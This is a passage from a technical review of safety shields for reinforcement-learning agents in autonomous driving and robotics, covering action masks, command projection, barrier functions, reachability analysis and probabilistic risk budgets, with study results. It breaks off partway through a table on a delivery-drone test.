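At the two crossroads, the lane check alone raised goal-reaching by about ten percentage points, even though it removed some of the agent's choices. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to explore. Work on games may explain why. Zabounidis and colleagues showed that when an agent learns to avoid an action that is wrong in the states it has seen, the action also becomes less likely in states it has yet to reach, including those where the action would be right. In Craftax, the probability that unmasked agents would go down a staircase when standing on one fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 before it began to recover. A driving agent could similarly learn to avoid a lane change that is usually dangerous but occasionally necessary, though nobody tested this on the driving agents.

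The result was reversed at the T-junction, where, under the lane check alone, the agent reached its goal slightly less often and collided more often. The collision rate rose from 1.4% to 2.4%, but the test set had only about 288 scenarios, so this is an increase from roughly four collisions to seven. In the training scenarios at the same junction, the lane check had slightly improved both the goal and collision rates.

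The full shield's goal-reaching rate of 25% to 30% is poor for a car. Krasowski and colleagues attribute it mainly to the cautious parameters that the guarantee required under their assumptions. The shield ignored traffic signs and lights, so it had to allow for cross traffic even where that traffic would have had to wait. The researchers had left out a fourth site, a more complex T-junction, because the shielded agent mostly just stopped there. They expected right-of-way rules to help, and early experiments at that site supported this.

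The record of no collisions also rests on several exclusions:

- The researchers removed all pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings.
- They dropped scenarios that did not start in an invariably safe state, and those in which another vehicle appeared close to the ego agent during its first planning cycle.
- They did not count collisions that they attributed to others.
- The agent knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and nothing blocked its view.

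The first exclusion matters most for city driving. The second is defensible in a test of the proof, which doesn't cover a car that starts in a bad position, but a car in traffic has to handle such situations. Even without these exclusions, the tests alone would be weak evidence, because with no collisions in about 1,450 scenarios, the true collision rate could still be as high as one in 500. The case for the shield depends on the proof and its assumptions, and the tests mainly show that the program behaves consistently with the proof.

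The shielded agents trained for 500,000 steps in about 24 hours, or 0.17 seconds per step. Computing time was more manageable than in the motorway study, even though the agents had 63 regular actions instead of three. The comparison is only rough because the motorway study used a different computer and planning cycle.

### Later work on discrete manoeuvres

Both studies are early, and later researchers addressed some of their gaps, including the lack of traffic rules. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) writes collision-avoidance rules for ships in temporal logic and lets the agent choose only manoeuvres that comply with them.

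For cars, *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) combines set-based prediction with three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake hard without reason, and obey the speed limit. A language model, instead of a reinforcement learning agent, ranks pairs of manoeuvres such as "decelerate" and "follow lane", and the program executes the first pair that passes the check. If none passes, it uses a fail-safe trajectory. The check took 0.033 seconds on average and would work the same way for a learned policy.

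They tested it on a simulated motorway where the other cars react to the ego agent, which recorded cars can't do. There were three levels of traffic, with 30 runs at each:

| Prediction used in the check | Traffic rules in the check | Runs without a collision | Time steps spent on fail-safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely path | No | 73–83% | 7% |
| Most likely path | Yes | 97–100% | 25–26% |
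| Set of possible motions | No | 100% | 4–8% |
| Set of possible motions | Yes | 100% | 26–27% |

Set-based prediction prevented all collisions without making the car brake much more often. When combined with set-based prediction, the traffic rules reduced the average distance travelled from 86–114 m to 70–86 m. Lin and colleagues attribute this reduction largely to the simulator, which tended to start the ego agent too close to the car ahead, so it spent the first few steps braking.

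The motorway shield of 2020 tests a specific trajectory. Lin and colleagues instead compute the set of states the ego agent could reach while avoiding all other road users, and accept a manoeuvre if this set never becomes empty. This check has a weakness that the motorway shield lacks, because they over-approximate the set with a simplified model that allows every motion the real car can perform and some it can't. Over-approximating the motions of other road users is safe, but the ego agent's set may contain only motions that the real car can't perform. The hard guarantee therefore has to come from the fail-safe trajectory that the program computes alongside.

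Other researchers went back to solving the whole game in advance. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a tool that searches every state of a traffic scenario for safe strategies, then restricts the agent to those strategies as it learns. The number of states still grows explosively, and the model is coarse, allowing a car only two turning rates.

It is still hard to say how the various masks compare. According to *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), no known study had used a realistic driving simulator to compare masks that respond to the current state.

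A fixed set of manoeuvres also has drawbacks. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues note that the work of building a mask grows in proportion to the number of actions, which encourages designers to keep the set small. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Xiao Wang, in which an agent with a discrete mask reached its goal less often than one whose continuous commands the shield corrected. They suggest that the masked agent may have done worse because it had only three actions.

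## How does a shield correct continuous steering and acceleration?

An agent limited to a short list of manoeuvres may miss the best action, which may lie between two of them. Many driving agents therefore choose acceleration and steering values from a continuous range. A shield can't test infinitely many commands one by one, so action projection searches for the safe command nearest to the one the agent proposed.

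In traffic, the search covers a whole plan. Let uₖ be the command at time step k, uₖᴿᴸ the agent's proposal for that step, and f the last step. Wang and Althoff choose the commands that minimise

Σₖ ‖uₖ − uₖᴿᴸ‖²

under three conditions:

- The plan obeys the car's equations of motion and the limits of its engine, brakes and steering.
- At every step k, the ego agent stays outside Oₖ, the area that other road users could occupy.
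- The final state lies in the invariably safe set, from which the ego agent can stay safe for unlimited time.

A proposal that already meets these conditions passes unchanged, because no correction is smaller than zero.

The second condition makes the problem hard. If a lorry has broken down in the middle of a wide road, the ego agent can pass it on the left or on the right, but the average of the two plans hits the lorry. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Standard solvers quickly find the nearest safe plan when the safe plans form a convex set with straight edges. The safe plans around an obstacle do not form a convex set, so the shield must also decide which way to go around it.

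### Reachable sets that keep track of the action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) computes the set of all states the ego agent could reach with any command. If an ordinary reachable set overlaps a forbidden area, some commands must be unsafe, but the set does not show which ones. The method therefore records how each reachable state depends on the command.

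A simplified case shows the idea. A car drives at 20 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². Write its acceleration as 8α, with α between −1 and 1. After one second it has travelled

20 + 4α + 0.1β metres,

where β, also between −1 and 1, stands for disturbances and modelling errors. The ordinary reachable set is the interval from 15.9 to 24.1 m. Suppose another car could occupy the road from 22 m onwards. The shield may choose α but must allow for every β, so it needs 20 + 4α + 0.1 < 22, or α < 0.475. If the agent proposes 6 m/s², the shield reduces this to just under 3.8 m/s².

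A real car's position depends nonlinearly on its commands, since the same steering angle has a larger effect at higher speed. Kochdumper and colleagues describe the reachable set with polynomials in several α and β terms. They enlarge each forbidden area by the greatest possible effect of the β terms, then turn each of its edges into an inequality for the α terms. A position is outside an area with straight edges if it lies beyond at least one of them. The optimiser represents the choice of edge with variables that can only be 0 or 1, and repeats the procedure for every time interval and obstacle. Such mixed-integer problems can take extremely long to solve in the worst case, but the correction took 0.004 seconds on average for a small simulated quadrotor, whose safe commands happened to form a convex set.

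The safe command nearest to the agent's proposal may differ from it in several inputs. In one example with two inputs, each on a scale from −1 to 1, the shield changes the proposal (0.3, 0) to (0.04, 0.2). Changing only the first input would have required a larger correction.

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 recorded and simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad database, using SPOT to predict the other vehicles' movements. The agent, which had trained without a shield, collided in 10 scenarios and reached the goal in 1,907 when driving on its own. With the shield, it had no collisions and reached the goal in 1,925. Prevented collisions can account for at most ten of the 18 extra successes, so the corrections must have helped in other ways too. Solving the optimisation problem took 0.043 seconds on average. To make it this fast, the researchers computed 60 reachable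 sets in advance and replaced the curved sets with slightly larger, straight-edged ones. This enlargement rules out some safe commands.

These results look much better than those of the motorway shield in the previous section, which lowered the goal-reaching rate by at least 7.5 percentage points. But the new shield checked only 0.8 seconds ahead and set no condition on a plan's final state. A car at 30 m/s needs 2.6 seconds to stop even when braking at 11.5 m/s², so a plan could pass the check and end in an inevitable collision state. The proof therefore covers only each 0.8-second plan, and the absence of collisions is a test result for those 2,000 scenarios. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or making every plan end in a safe stop.

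They also ran the shield on a real model racing car 51 cm long. Recordings of the car's motion showed how far it could deviate from the equations, and the shield treated this deviation as a disturbance. The unshielded car hit an obstacle, while the shielded one drove around it and reached the goal. Each correction took 0.14 seconds. A shield can allow for such delays by starting its calculation from every state the car might reach while the program is still running.

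### Driving corridors

Wang and Althoff's shield chooses which way to go before it optimises. It computes the ego agent's reachable set step by step and removes the areas that obstacles are predicted to occupy. The remaining areas form a graph, with a link wherever the ego agent can get from one area to another in one time step. A driving corridor is a path through this graph, such as "stay behind the lorry, then move left". The shield keeps only corridors that end in the invariably safe set, and first tries the one closest to the agent's desired lateral position.

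Within a corridor, the limits on position at each step are simple intervals. The car's sideways movement depends on its speed, so the shield first optimises the motion along the road and then, with the speeds fixed, the motion across it. Both problems are convex quadratic programs, which solvers handle quickly. The split can miss a solution, since a different speed profile might have made the sideways motion possible.

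The final condition must be convex too, and the safe-distance rule is not always convex. Suppose the ego agent is about to move in front of a car driving at 30 m/s, both can brake at 10 m/s², and reaction time is zero. At speed v, the ego agent needs a gap of (900 − v²)/20 metres to the car behind, which is 40 m at 10 m/s and 0 m at 30 m/s. Halfway between these two safe states, it would drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, but the rule requires 25 m.

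Wang and Althoff replace the curved limit with a straight line and shift the line until no unsafe state remains on its safe side. In this example, the ego agent would need a gap 5 m larger than the rule requires at 10 and 30 m/s, and exactly the required gap at 20 m/s. In their motorway scenarios, the simplified set kept 92% of the original area on average. The calculation took 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 186 for a general-purpose method that kept 91%.

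Their first experiment on the highD motorway recordings fed the shield random commands. Of the runs, 47% ran out of time, 24% reached the goal, and the rest either had no safe starting plan or ended when another vehicle hit the ego agent. The ego agent never caused a collision or left the road. The success of so many random runs suggests that many goals were easy to reach, so goal-reaching rates on these recordings are a poor measure of driving skill.

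They then trained an agent with PPO on the 2,352 scenarios that had a safe starting plan along the road. Every 0.4 seconds, the policy proposed commands for the next two seconds. An unshielded agent crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of its training. The shielded agent never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned much faster.

The shield took 473 milliseconds per planning cycle on average, including 112 for the two optimisations. It needs a new plan every 400 milliseconds, so the tested version was too slow for a real road. Wang and Althoff expect to save time by removing the program's slower Python parts.

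### Barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the ego agent may approach danger, without planning a trajectory. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The shield accepts a command only if

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. For many vehicles the condition is linear in the command, and the projection is then a small quadratic program.

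When the obstacle moves, h changes even if the ego agent stands still. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) therefore splits ḣ into a part that depends on the ego agent and a part that depends on the other vehicles, and uses a worst-case value for the second part.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards an obstacle at speed u and must keep at least 2 m away. Let h = d − 2, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, and let γ be 1 per second. If the designer assumes the obstacle stands still, then ḣ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ d − 2. If the obstacle may approach at up to 1.5 m/s, the worst case is ḣ = −u − 1.5, which gives u ≤ d − 3.5.

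| Distance | Speed allowed if the obstacle is static | Speed allowed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | up to 3 m/s | up to 1.5 m/s |
| 3.5 m | up to 1.5 m/s | 0 |
| 3 m | up to 1 m/s | at least 0.5 m/s backwards |
| 2 m | 0 | at least 1.5 m/s backwards |

Under the static rule, a robot that starts 5 m from an approaching obstacle and drives towards it as fast as permitted breaks the 2 m limit after 1.1 seconds. The worst-case rule prevents this if the robot can reverse at 1.5 m/s. A robot that can't reverse has no permitted command at any distance below 3.5 m. The rule is also conservative, because it stops the robot from getting closer than 3.5 m even if the obstacle never moves.

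Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a permitted command always exists if commands can be arbitrarily large, but that when commands are limited, the barrier must be carefully designed to ensure one exists. They give design rules that need only a simulator of the robot, not its equations. In the Safety Gym benchmark, their agents had no safety violations and earned about 95% of the reward of leading safe learning methods. The proof assumes that the robot can produce any acceleration and turning rate relative to the obstacle, within stated bounds, which would not hold if an obstacle manoeuvred harder than the robot could compensate for.

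The robot in the example sets its speed directly, but a car sets its acceleration and takes time to slow down, so its barrier must include a braking distance. Wang's barrier is the gap to the car ahead minus the safe following distance. If another car cuts in illegally, the shield may have no command that restores the safe distance within one time step. It then permits a slower return to safety, but no slower than necessary.

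Wang trained agents on highD and tested them both on held-out recordings and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other cars react to the ego agent. One shielded agent also lost points in proportion to the size of each correction. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each agent reached the goal, with the collision rate in brackets:

| Agent | highD recordings | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 83.4% (3.1%) | 88.0% (0.9%) |
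| Shield | 93.2% (0%) | 68.8% (0%) |
| Shield and penalty | 88.1% (0%) | 82.4% (0%) |
| Shield removed after training | 47.7% (29.3%) | 35.3% (4.5%) |
| Shield and penalty, shield removed | 90.0% (4.3%) | 81.8% (0.8%) |

The shield raised the goal-reaching rate by ten percentage points on recorded traffic but lowered it by 19 points in SUMO. The penalty recovered most of that drop. Without the shield, an agent trained with the penalty drove about as safely as one that had never had a shield. The lane-change agent with an action mask from the previous section had a goal-reaching rate of 85.7% on the same recordings.

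Wang describes the method as safe for unlimited time under legal assumptions, but Wang and Althoff list it as safe for only one time step in a later table. The shorter guarantee seems right, because the method assumes that ḣ stays constant during each step, and Wang acknowledges that its bound on the sideways movement of a car merging illegally is not formally correct.

This is the earlier method that failed more often with longer planning horizons in Wang and Althoff's tests, while their own shield caused no accidents at any horizon. However, the original method corrected only one 0.04-second step at a time, and Wang and Althoff had to extend it to longer plans. Its weakness was how it predicted other traffic, not its use of barrier functions in general.

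Newer barriers account for the obstacle's velocity. *SC3BF* (2026) restricts relative velocities that point towards a collision, but less strictly when the obstacle is far away. In simulations with up to 100 moving obstacles, robots using this barrier reached the goal in 92%, 67% and 27% of runs at the three obstacle counts tested, compared with 84%, 48% and 17% for an earlier barrier of the same kind.

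### Reachability as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates which states are safe, whereas a designer who writes down a barrier has to guess. It does this by treating the encounter as a game. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) write x for the state, u for the ego agent's control and w for the worst-case disturbance, which here is the obstacle's motion. A function ℓ(x) measures the distance to failure and is zero or negative once failure has occurred. The ego agent tries to keep ℓ large, and the obstacle tries to make it small. The value V(x) is the lowest ℓ reached from x within the chosen horizon if both play optimally.

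If V is zero or negative, the obstacle can force a collision whatever the ego agent does. From any state where V is positive, the ego agent has a control that keeps it safe until the end of the horizon. These states are the continuous counterpart of the winning region, except that the horizon may be finite.

For the robot that must keep 2 m away, ℓ = d − 2. If it can't reverse, the best it can do is stand still while the obstacle approaches at 1.5 m/s, so the value over a horizon of T seconds is V = d − 2 − 1.5T. Over two seconds the robot is safe only beyond 5 m, and over unlimited time it is not safe at any distance. If it can reverse at 1.5 m/s, V = d − 2 for every horizon. The barrier h = d − 2 is therefore sound for the second robot and wrong for the first, which the designer would have to notice unaided without computing V. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's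 Maximum Principle* (2026) similarly states that this kind of reachability avoids some of the short-sightedness of barrier functions because it includes a horizon.

For less simple motion, a program starts with V = ℓ and works backwards in time. If p is the gradient of V, and F(x, u, w) is the velocity of the state, then V changes along the motion at the rate p·F(x, u, w). At each small step the program calculates

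max over u of min over w of p·F(x, u, w)

and updates V accordingly. It never lets V rise again, so a state from which the obstacle can force a collision within a short time also counts as unsafe for longer horizons.

The program stores V at the points of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Shields that solve a whole game in advance have the same problem. With 51 points per variable, the grid has about 133,000 points for three variables and 345 million for five. Two cars at fixed speeds need three variables, two for their relative position and one for their relative heading. If both speeds can change, they need five, and another car would add about four more.

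*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables, with even small problems taking seconds to minutes to compute. Weekly and Bayen have since made small problems much faster to solve. On a workstation graphics processor, their solver took 9 milliseconds for a pursuit game with three variables. A game with four took 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid and 0.22 seconds on a finer one. A shield could therefore recalculate the safe states of a single encounter whenever the road becomes slippery or the assumptions about the other driver change. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested the solver for this use, and they acknowledge that the exponential growth remains.

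Other programs avoid the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a neural network for a game with ten variables, in which two pursuers chase an evader. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling for a game with 45 variables. A grid of 101 points per variable would need about 10⁹⁰ cells, so there is no grid solution to check the result against. Neural approximations are also harder to certify, as Weekly and Bayen point out, so a shield that relies on one has no hard guarantee until someone verifies the approximation separately.

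### Horizon, obstacles and computing time

The methods differ most in how far ahead their guarantees extend and in what they let other road users do:

| Method | Guarantee in the work described | Movements of others it covers | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-dependent reachable sets | 0.8 s in the traffic test | All motions within physical limits and traffic rules | 0.043 s for the correction alone |
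| Driving corridors | Unlimited, if others obey the rules | The same | 0.473 s for the whole shield |
| Barrier functions on motorways | One step of 0.04 s, by the stricter reading | Mainly full braking in the lane | One small quadratic program per step |
| Hamilton-Jacobi grid | Any chosen horizon | Any motion within the game's limits | 0.009 s for three variables, 0.22 s for four on a fine grid |

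The times were measured on different computers and cover different work. The fairest comparison between the first two methods is 0.043 seconds for a correction in one and 0.112 seconds for the two optimisations in the other.

For a car among several others, driving corridors give the strongest guarantee of the four methods, but the tested program was too slow to finish within its planning cycle. A barrier is much simpler and may be enough for following a car in one lane, where the worst case is the lead car braking fully. The Hamilton-Jacobi method makes the fewest assumptions about how either side will act, but it can handle only one or two other vehicles at a time.

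### What projection hides from the learning agent

Correcting commands also changes what the agent can learn from them. In the first section's example, the largest safe acceleration was +1.6 m/s². Proposals of +2 and +5 would both become +1.6 and earn the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the more sensible one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

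The effect on learning depends on where the designer places the shield. If the shield is part of the environment, the learning algorithm receives only its own proposal and the resulting reward. Many algorithms decide how to adjust the policy using a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. A perfect critic would give proposals of +2 and +5 the same value, so its slope between them would be zero. If the shield is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates how the corrected command changes with the proposal, and this slope is exactly zero above +1.6. With several inputs, only the part of the signal perpendicular to the safe boundary disappears.

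Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. The updates during learning are also identical for some algorithms with randomised policies. They differ for deterministic policies, and aliasing did more harm in the experiments when the shield was part of the policy. One likely reason is that a real critic is imperfect and its slope is rarely exactly zero.

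The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. The penalty for proposing +5 m/s² is then about 70 times the penalty for proposing +2 m/s², because the corrections are 3.4 and 0.4 m/s². With suitable remedies, agents with the shield inside the policy matched or outperformed the others in a range of tasks. A similar penalty helped Wang's agents in SUMO but lowered their goal-reaching rate by five points on the recordings.

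Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a differentiable simulator, which calculates directly how each command affects the reward. Such agents depend heavily on the signal that projection removes. The researchers compared projection with a ray mask, which moves every command towards the centre of the safe set by an amount that depends on its distance from the centre. If the car can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² and everything from −8 to +1.6 is safe, the two give these results:

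| Proposed acceleration | After projection | After the ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.8 m/s² |
| +2 m/s² | +1.6 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| +5 m/s² | +1.6 m/s² | +0.3 m/s² |

The ray mask maps different proposals to different commands, so the agent still receives a learning signal, but it also alters commands that were already safe. On a quadrotor balancing task, where a return closer to zero is better, agents scored −157 without a shield, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. Penalizing the agent for corrections raised the projection score to about the unshielded level.

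PPO, by contrast, which estimates the effect of its commands by trial and error, did better with projection on the same task. Its return improved from −1,710 without a shield to −402 with one, probably because the shield kept the agent near the balanced position it was supposed to find. Lost gradients are therefore not an equal concern for every learning algorithm.

The other two tasks were balancing a pendulum and running a household's battery and heat pump, so none of the three involved moving obstacles. On the pendulum, projection made computation 4.5 to 5.1 times slower and the ray mask 7.5 to 9.9 times slower. In traffic, the shield would also have to recalculate the safe set as the other vehicles moved.

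## What can be guaranteed when others' behaviour is probabilistic?

Most of the shields described so far guard against every movement their model allows, however unlikely. They treat a pedestrian who steps out one time in ten the same as one who does so one time in a million. A probabilistic shield takes these probabilities into account, so it can permit more actions. But it needs a model of how likely each movement is, as well as which movements are possible, and its guarantee still allows some collisions.

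### One pedestrian, two seconds

The model is a Markov decision process in which the ego agent chooses its actions and everyone else moves at random, with known probabilities. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a future collision that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 if the collision has already happened. Otherwise

V(s) = min over a of Q(s, a),  where Q(s, a) = Σ_z T(s, a, z)·V(z).

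Here z ranges over the possible next states, and T gives their probabilities. Q(s, a) is the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible from then on. The shield blocks the action if this risk exceeds a threshold λ.

Suppose a car is two seconds from a zebra crossing and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. During the first second, the pedestrian steps onto the road with probability 0.1. The risk in the second second depends on whether that happened and on what the car does:

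| Pedestrian after one second | Probability | Risk if the car drives on | Risk if the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Still at the kerb | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |

A car that keeps its speed for the first second can no longer stop, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.089. A car that slows down can still stop in either case, so its lowest achievable risk is 0. With λ = 0.05, the shield blocks keeping speed and allows slowing down. One second later, the shield forces the car to stop if the pedestrian is on the road, but lets it drive on if the pedestrian is still at the kerb.

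Some shields instead use a relative threshold and permit an action if δ·Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest achievable risk. At least one action always passes, but the rule is strict when the lowest achievable risk is low and lenient when it is high. At the crossing the lowest risk is 0, so the rule permits only actions with no risk. If the safest action had a risk of 0.3, the rule would also permit one with a risk of 0.6. With a fixed threshold below 0.3, no action would pass, and the shield would fall back on the safest one as usual.

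### Small risks over a long drive

The calculated risk of slowing down was 0, based on the assumption that the car would then stop. But the shield also lets the car drive on past a waiting pedestrian, and a car that always does so has a total risk of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Both actions passed the shield's check, which does not add up their risks.

The risks from individual decisions can add up to a large total over a long drive. Suppose the threshold is 0.0001 and the agent takes the full risk allowed at each decision. The probability of a collision within n decisions is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. At one decision per second, that is 30% after an hour and 97% after ten hours. To keep the total for one hour at 0.0001, the designer would have to lower the threshold to about one in 36 million, which would make the shield nearly as cautious as one with a hard guarantee. Real drives should be much safer than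 this, since many decisions on an open road carry almost no risk, but the shield's proof doesn't rule out the worst case.

One response is to calculate the risk only for the next k steps, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) do in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, as in the five-cell corridor. Over k steps, the actions differ in risk, but the agent can still reach a state in which all of them are dangerous.

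### Calculating while the agent is on its way

Computing a shield in advance requires calculating the risk of every action in every state. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield of this kind that took about six hours to compute, even though the calculation covered only ten steps ahead and one opponent at a time. Their alternative, first presented in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), computes risks only for states the agent could soon reach.

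Computing the shield at runtime suits agents that don't have to decide at every step. A service robot that enters a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the far end. In the meantime, the shield computes where the other robots could be by then and how probable each arrangement is. For each arrangement, it then calculates the lowest collision risk achievable over the following h steps for each corridor the robot could take next. By the time the robot arrives, the shield has determined which corridors to block.

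The calculated risk is an average over the others' possible moves. Suppose another robot will turn left or right with equal probability, and the left corridor has a risk of 0.4 in one case and 0 in the other. The program assigns the corridor a risk of 0.2. Once the program observes the turn, it can replace this average with 0.4 or 0, if there is time before the next decision.

Könighofer and colleagues ran their tests on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to collect its own apples first or cut the other off. They timed 200 calculations for each horizon, meaning the number of steps ahead that each calculation covered. Up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. The length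 of the snakes made little difference.

With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent lost no training games to collisions. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with its shield, while an agent that had trained and played without one won 54. The researchers then trained more capable agents with neural networks, some of which lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. These are the results for agents with an incentive to cut off the other snake, each of which played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

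| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalty, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield and penalty, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

As with the motorway agents, training behind a shield made the agents worse at playing without one. The penalty recovered less than half of the loss. Könighofer and colleagues suspect the penalty didn't recover more because it punishes actions that might cause a crash several moves later, which makes the connection harder to learn.

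The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the answer is late, as a robot can at the end of a corridor but a car on a motorway can't. The method also uses a simple model of the opponents, in which each one chooses its next corridor with probabilities that depend only on where it is, so it never responds to the ego agent.

### Turning left across traffic

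An early application to driving did include road users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues trained an agent to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. The agent could brake at 4 or 2 m/s², keep its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s². A pedestrian walked at 1 m/s on average, with random changes of speed. Another car gave way to the pedestrian and otherwise followed simple priority rules, with random variation in its acceleration. The shield permitted an action only if the agent could still have a probability above 0.9999 of completing the turn without a collision.

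The table gives the collision rate over 10,000 simulations, with the average number of time steps to complete the turn in brackets:

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% (41.8) | 2.18% (26.6) | 3.62% (42.1) |
| Learning, no shield | 0.63% (22.7) | 0.2% (14.8) | 0.96% (22.2) |
| Learning with shield | 0% (17.2) | 0% (22.4) | 0% (28.5) |
| Random choice of permitted actions | 0% (77.1) | 0% (76.3) | 0% (87.3) |

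With both road users present, the shielded agent took 28% longer than the unshielded one. Tuning the collision penalty did not make the unshielded agent as safe, and with the largest penalty it never left its starting position.

Bouton and colleagues argue that the guarantee of 0.9999 carries over to the trained policy because the agent chooses only permitted actions. The pedestrian example shows that this doesn't follow, since the threshold applies to each action separately. The random policy had no collisions in 10,000 runs. If each of its 87 decisions per run had carried the full permitted risk of 0.0001, there would have been around 87 collisions, so risk evidently accumulated much more slowly than in the worst case. But the test can't confirm the figure of 0.9999, because a policy with exactly that level of safety would get through 10,000 runs without a collision 37% of the time.

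A second study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019), by Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, added more cars and pedestrians, noisy sensors and blocked views. Its shield uses a model with one car and one pedestrian, which already has about 23 million states. In a busier scene, the program checks every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and uses the highest risk it finds. Five neural networks together estimate where hidden road users might be.

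The shielded agent again had no collisions in any of five test scenarios. In the busiest one, it was about as fast as an unshielded agent and roughly twice as fast as the hand-written rules. But with more than seven cars and one pedestrian, each decision took longer than the 0.1 seconds available. Using the highest individual risk also understates the danger in a crowd. If ten cars each pose a separate risk of 0.0001, the total is close to 0.001, and it can be higher if avoiding one car means driving towards another.

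### A risk budget for the whole run

Later work limits the total risk directly. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget q, which starts at the permitted total p. Before each action, the agent must assign a budget q(z) to every possible next state z, subject to two conditions:

q(z) ≥ V(z)  and  Σ_z T(s, a, z)·q(z) ≤ q.

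The risk budget for each state must be at least V, the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the average budget must not grow. A collision state has V = 1, so its budget must be 1. If the average budget never exceeds p, the probability of reaching a collision therefore can't exceed p.

Suppose the total risk budget at the zebra crossing is 0.01. Keeping speed has a risk of 0.089, so the shield blocks it. If the car slows down, it can budget 0 for the case where the pedestrian steps out, because it will stop in that case anyway. That leaves 0.01/0.9 ≈ 0.011 for the case where the pedestrian stays at the kerb, which is enough to cover the 0.01 risk of driving on. With a total budget of 0.005, only 0.0056 would be left for that case, so the car would have to stop or choose at random, driving on at most 56% of the time.

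Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a policy trained with this shield stays within the limit and that, if the shield uses the exact V, the best such policy gets as much reward as any policy that respects the limit. In one test, a version of Pac-Man with a moving ghost and a limit of 1% per game, the agent stayed within the limit throughout training and got more reward than agents trained with two standard methods based on cost limits. The shield's model of this game had over 100,000 states. However, the shield requires the probabilities of the ghost's movements.

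Such a budget solves a problem that a shield can't solve by monitoring actions alone. Suppose a car will meet either a cyclist or a pedestrian, with equal probability. In each case, a hasty action causes a collision with probability 0.02, while a careful one is safe. The total collision probability must not exceed 0.01. An agent that is hasty only with cyclists or only with pedestrians is within the limit, but one that is hasty with both has a total risk of 0.02. When the car meets a cyclist and the agent proposes the hasty action, the shield can't determine whether the agent would also be hasty with a pedestrian. Always blocking the action would interfere with a safe policy, but permitting it with both cyclists and pedestrians would let an agent exceed the limit.

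*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves with a similar example that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield of this kind can both guarantee the limit in every model and leave every safe policy unchanged. A shield with a limit of 0 can do both. Agents with a risk budget avoid this conflict because they must declare in advance how much risk they would take in each case.

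Heck and colleagues instead leave the decision to the shield, which might, for example, permit hasty actions only with cyclists. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions and records what the agent proposes. After each run, it adds a proposal to the permitted set if the worst policy the larger set allows would still respect the limit. It must not expand the set during a run, because the updates could together permit an unsafe policy even if each version of the shield is safe.

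In one test, a delivery drone had to cross a zone where it could crash into other drones. The agent ignored safety and had a 24% risk of a crash without a shield. The table shows its risk with different shields, and in brackets the share of its proposed actions that each shield permitted:

| Shield | Limit of 5% | Limit of 20% |
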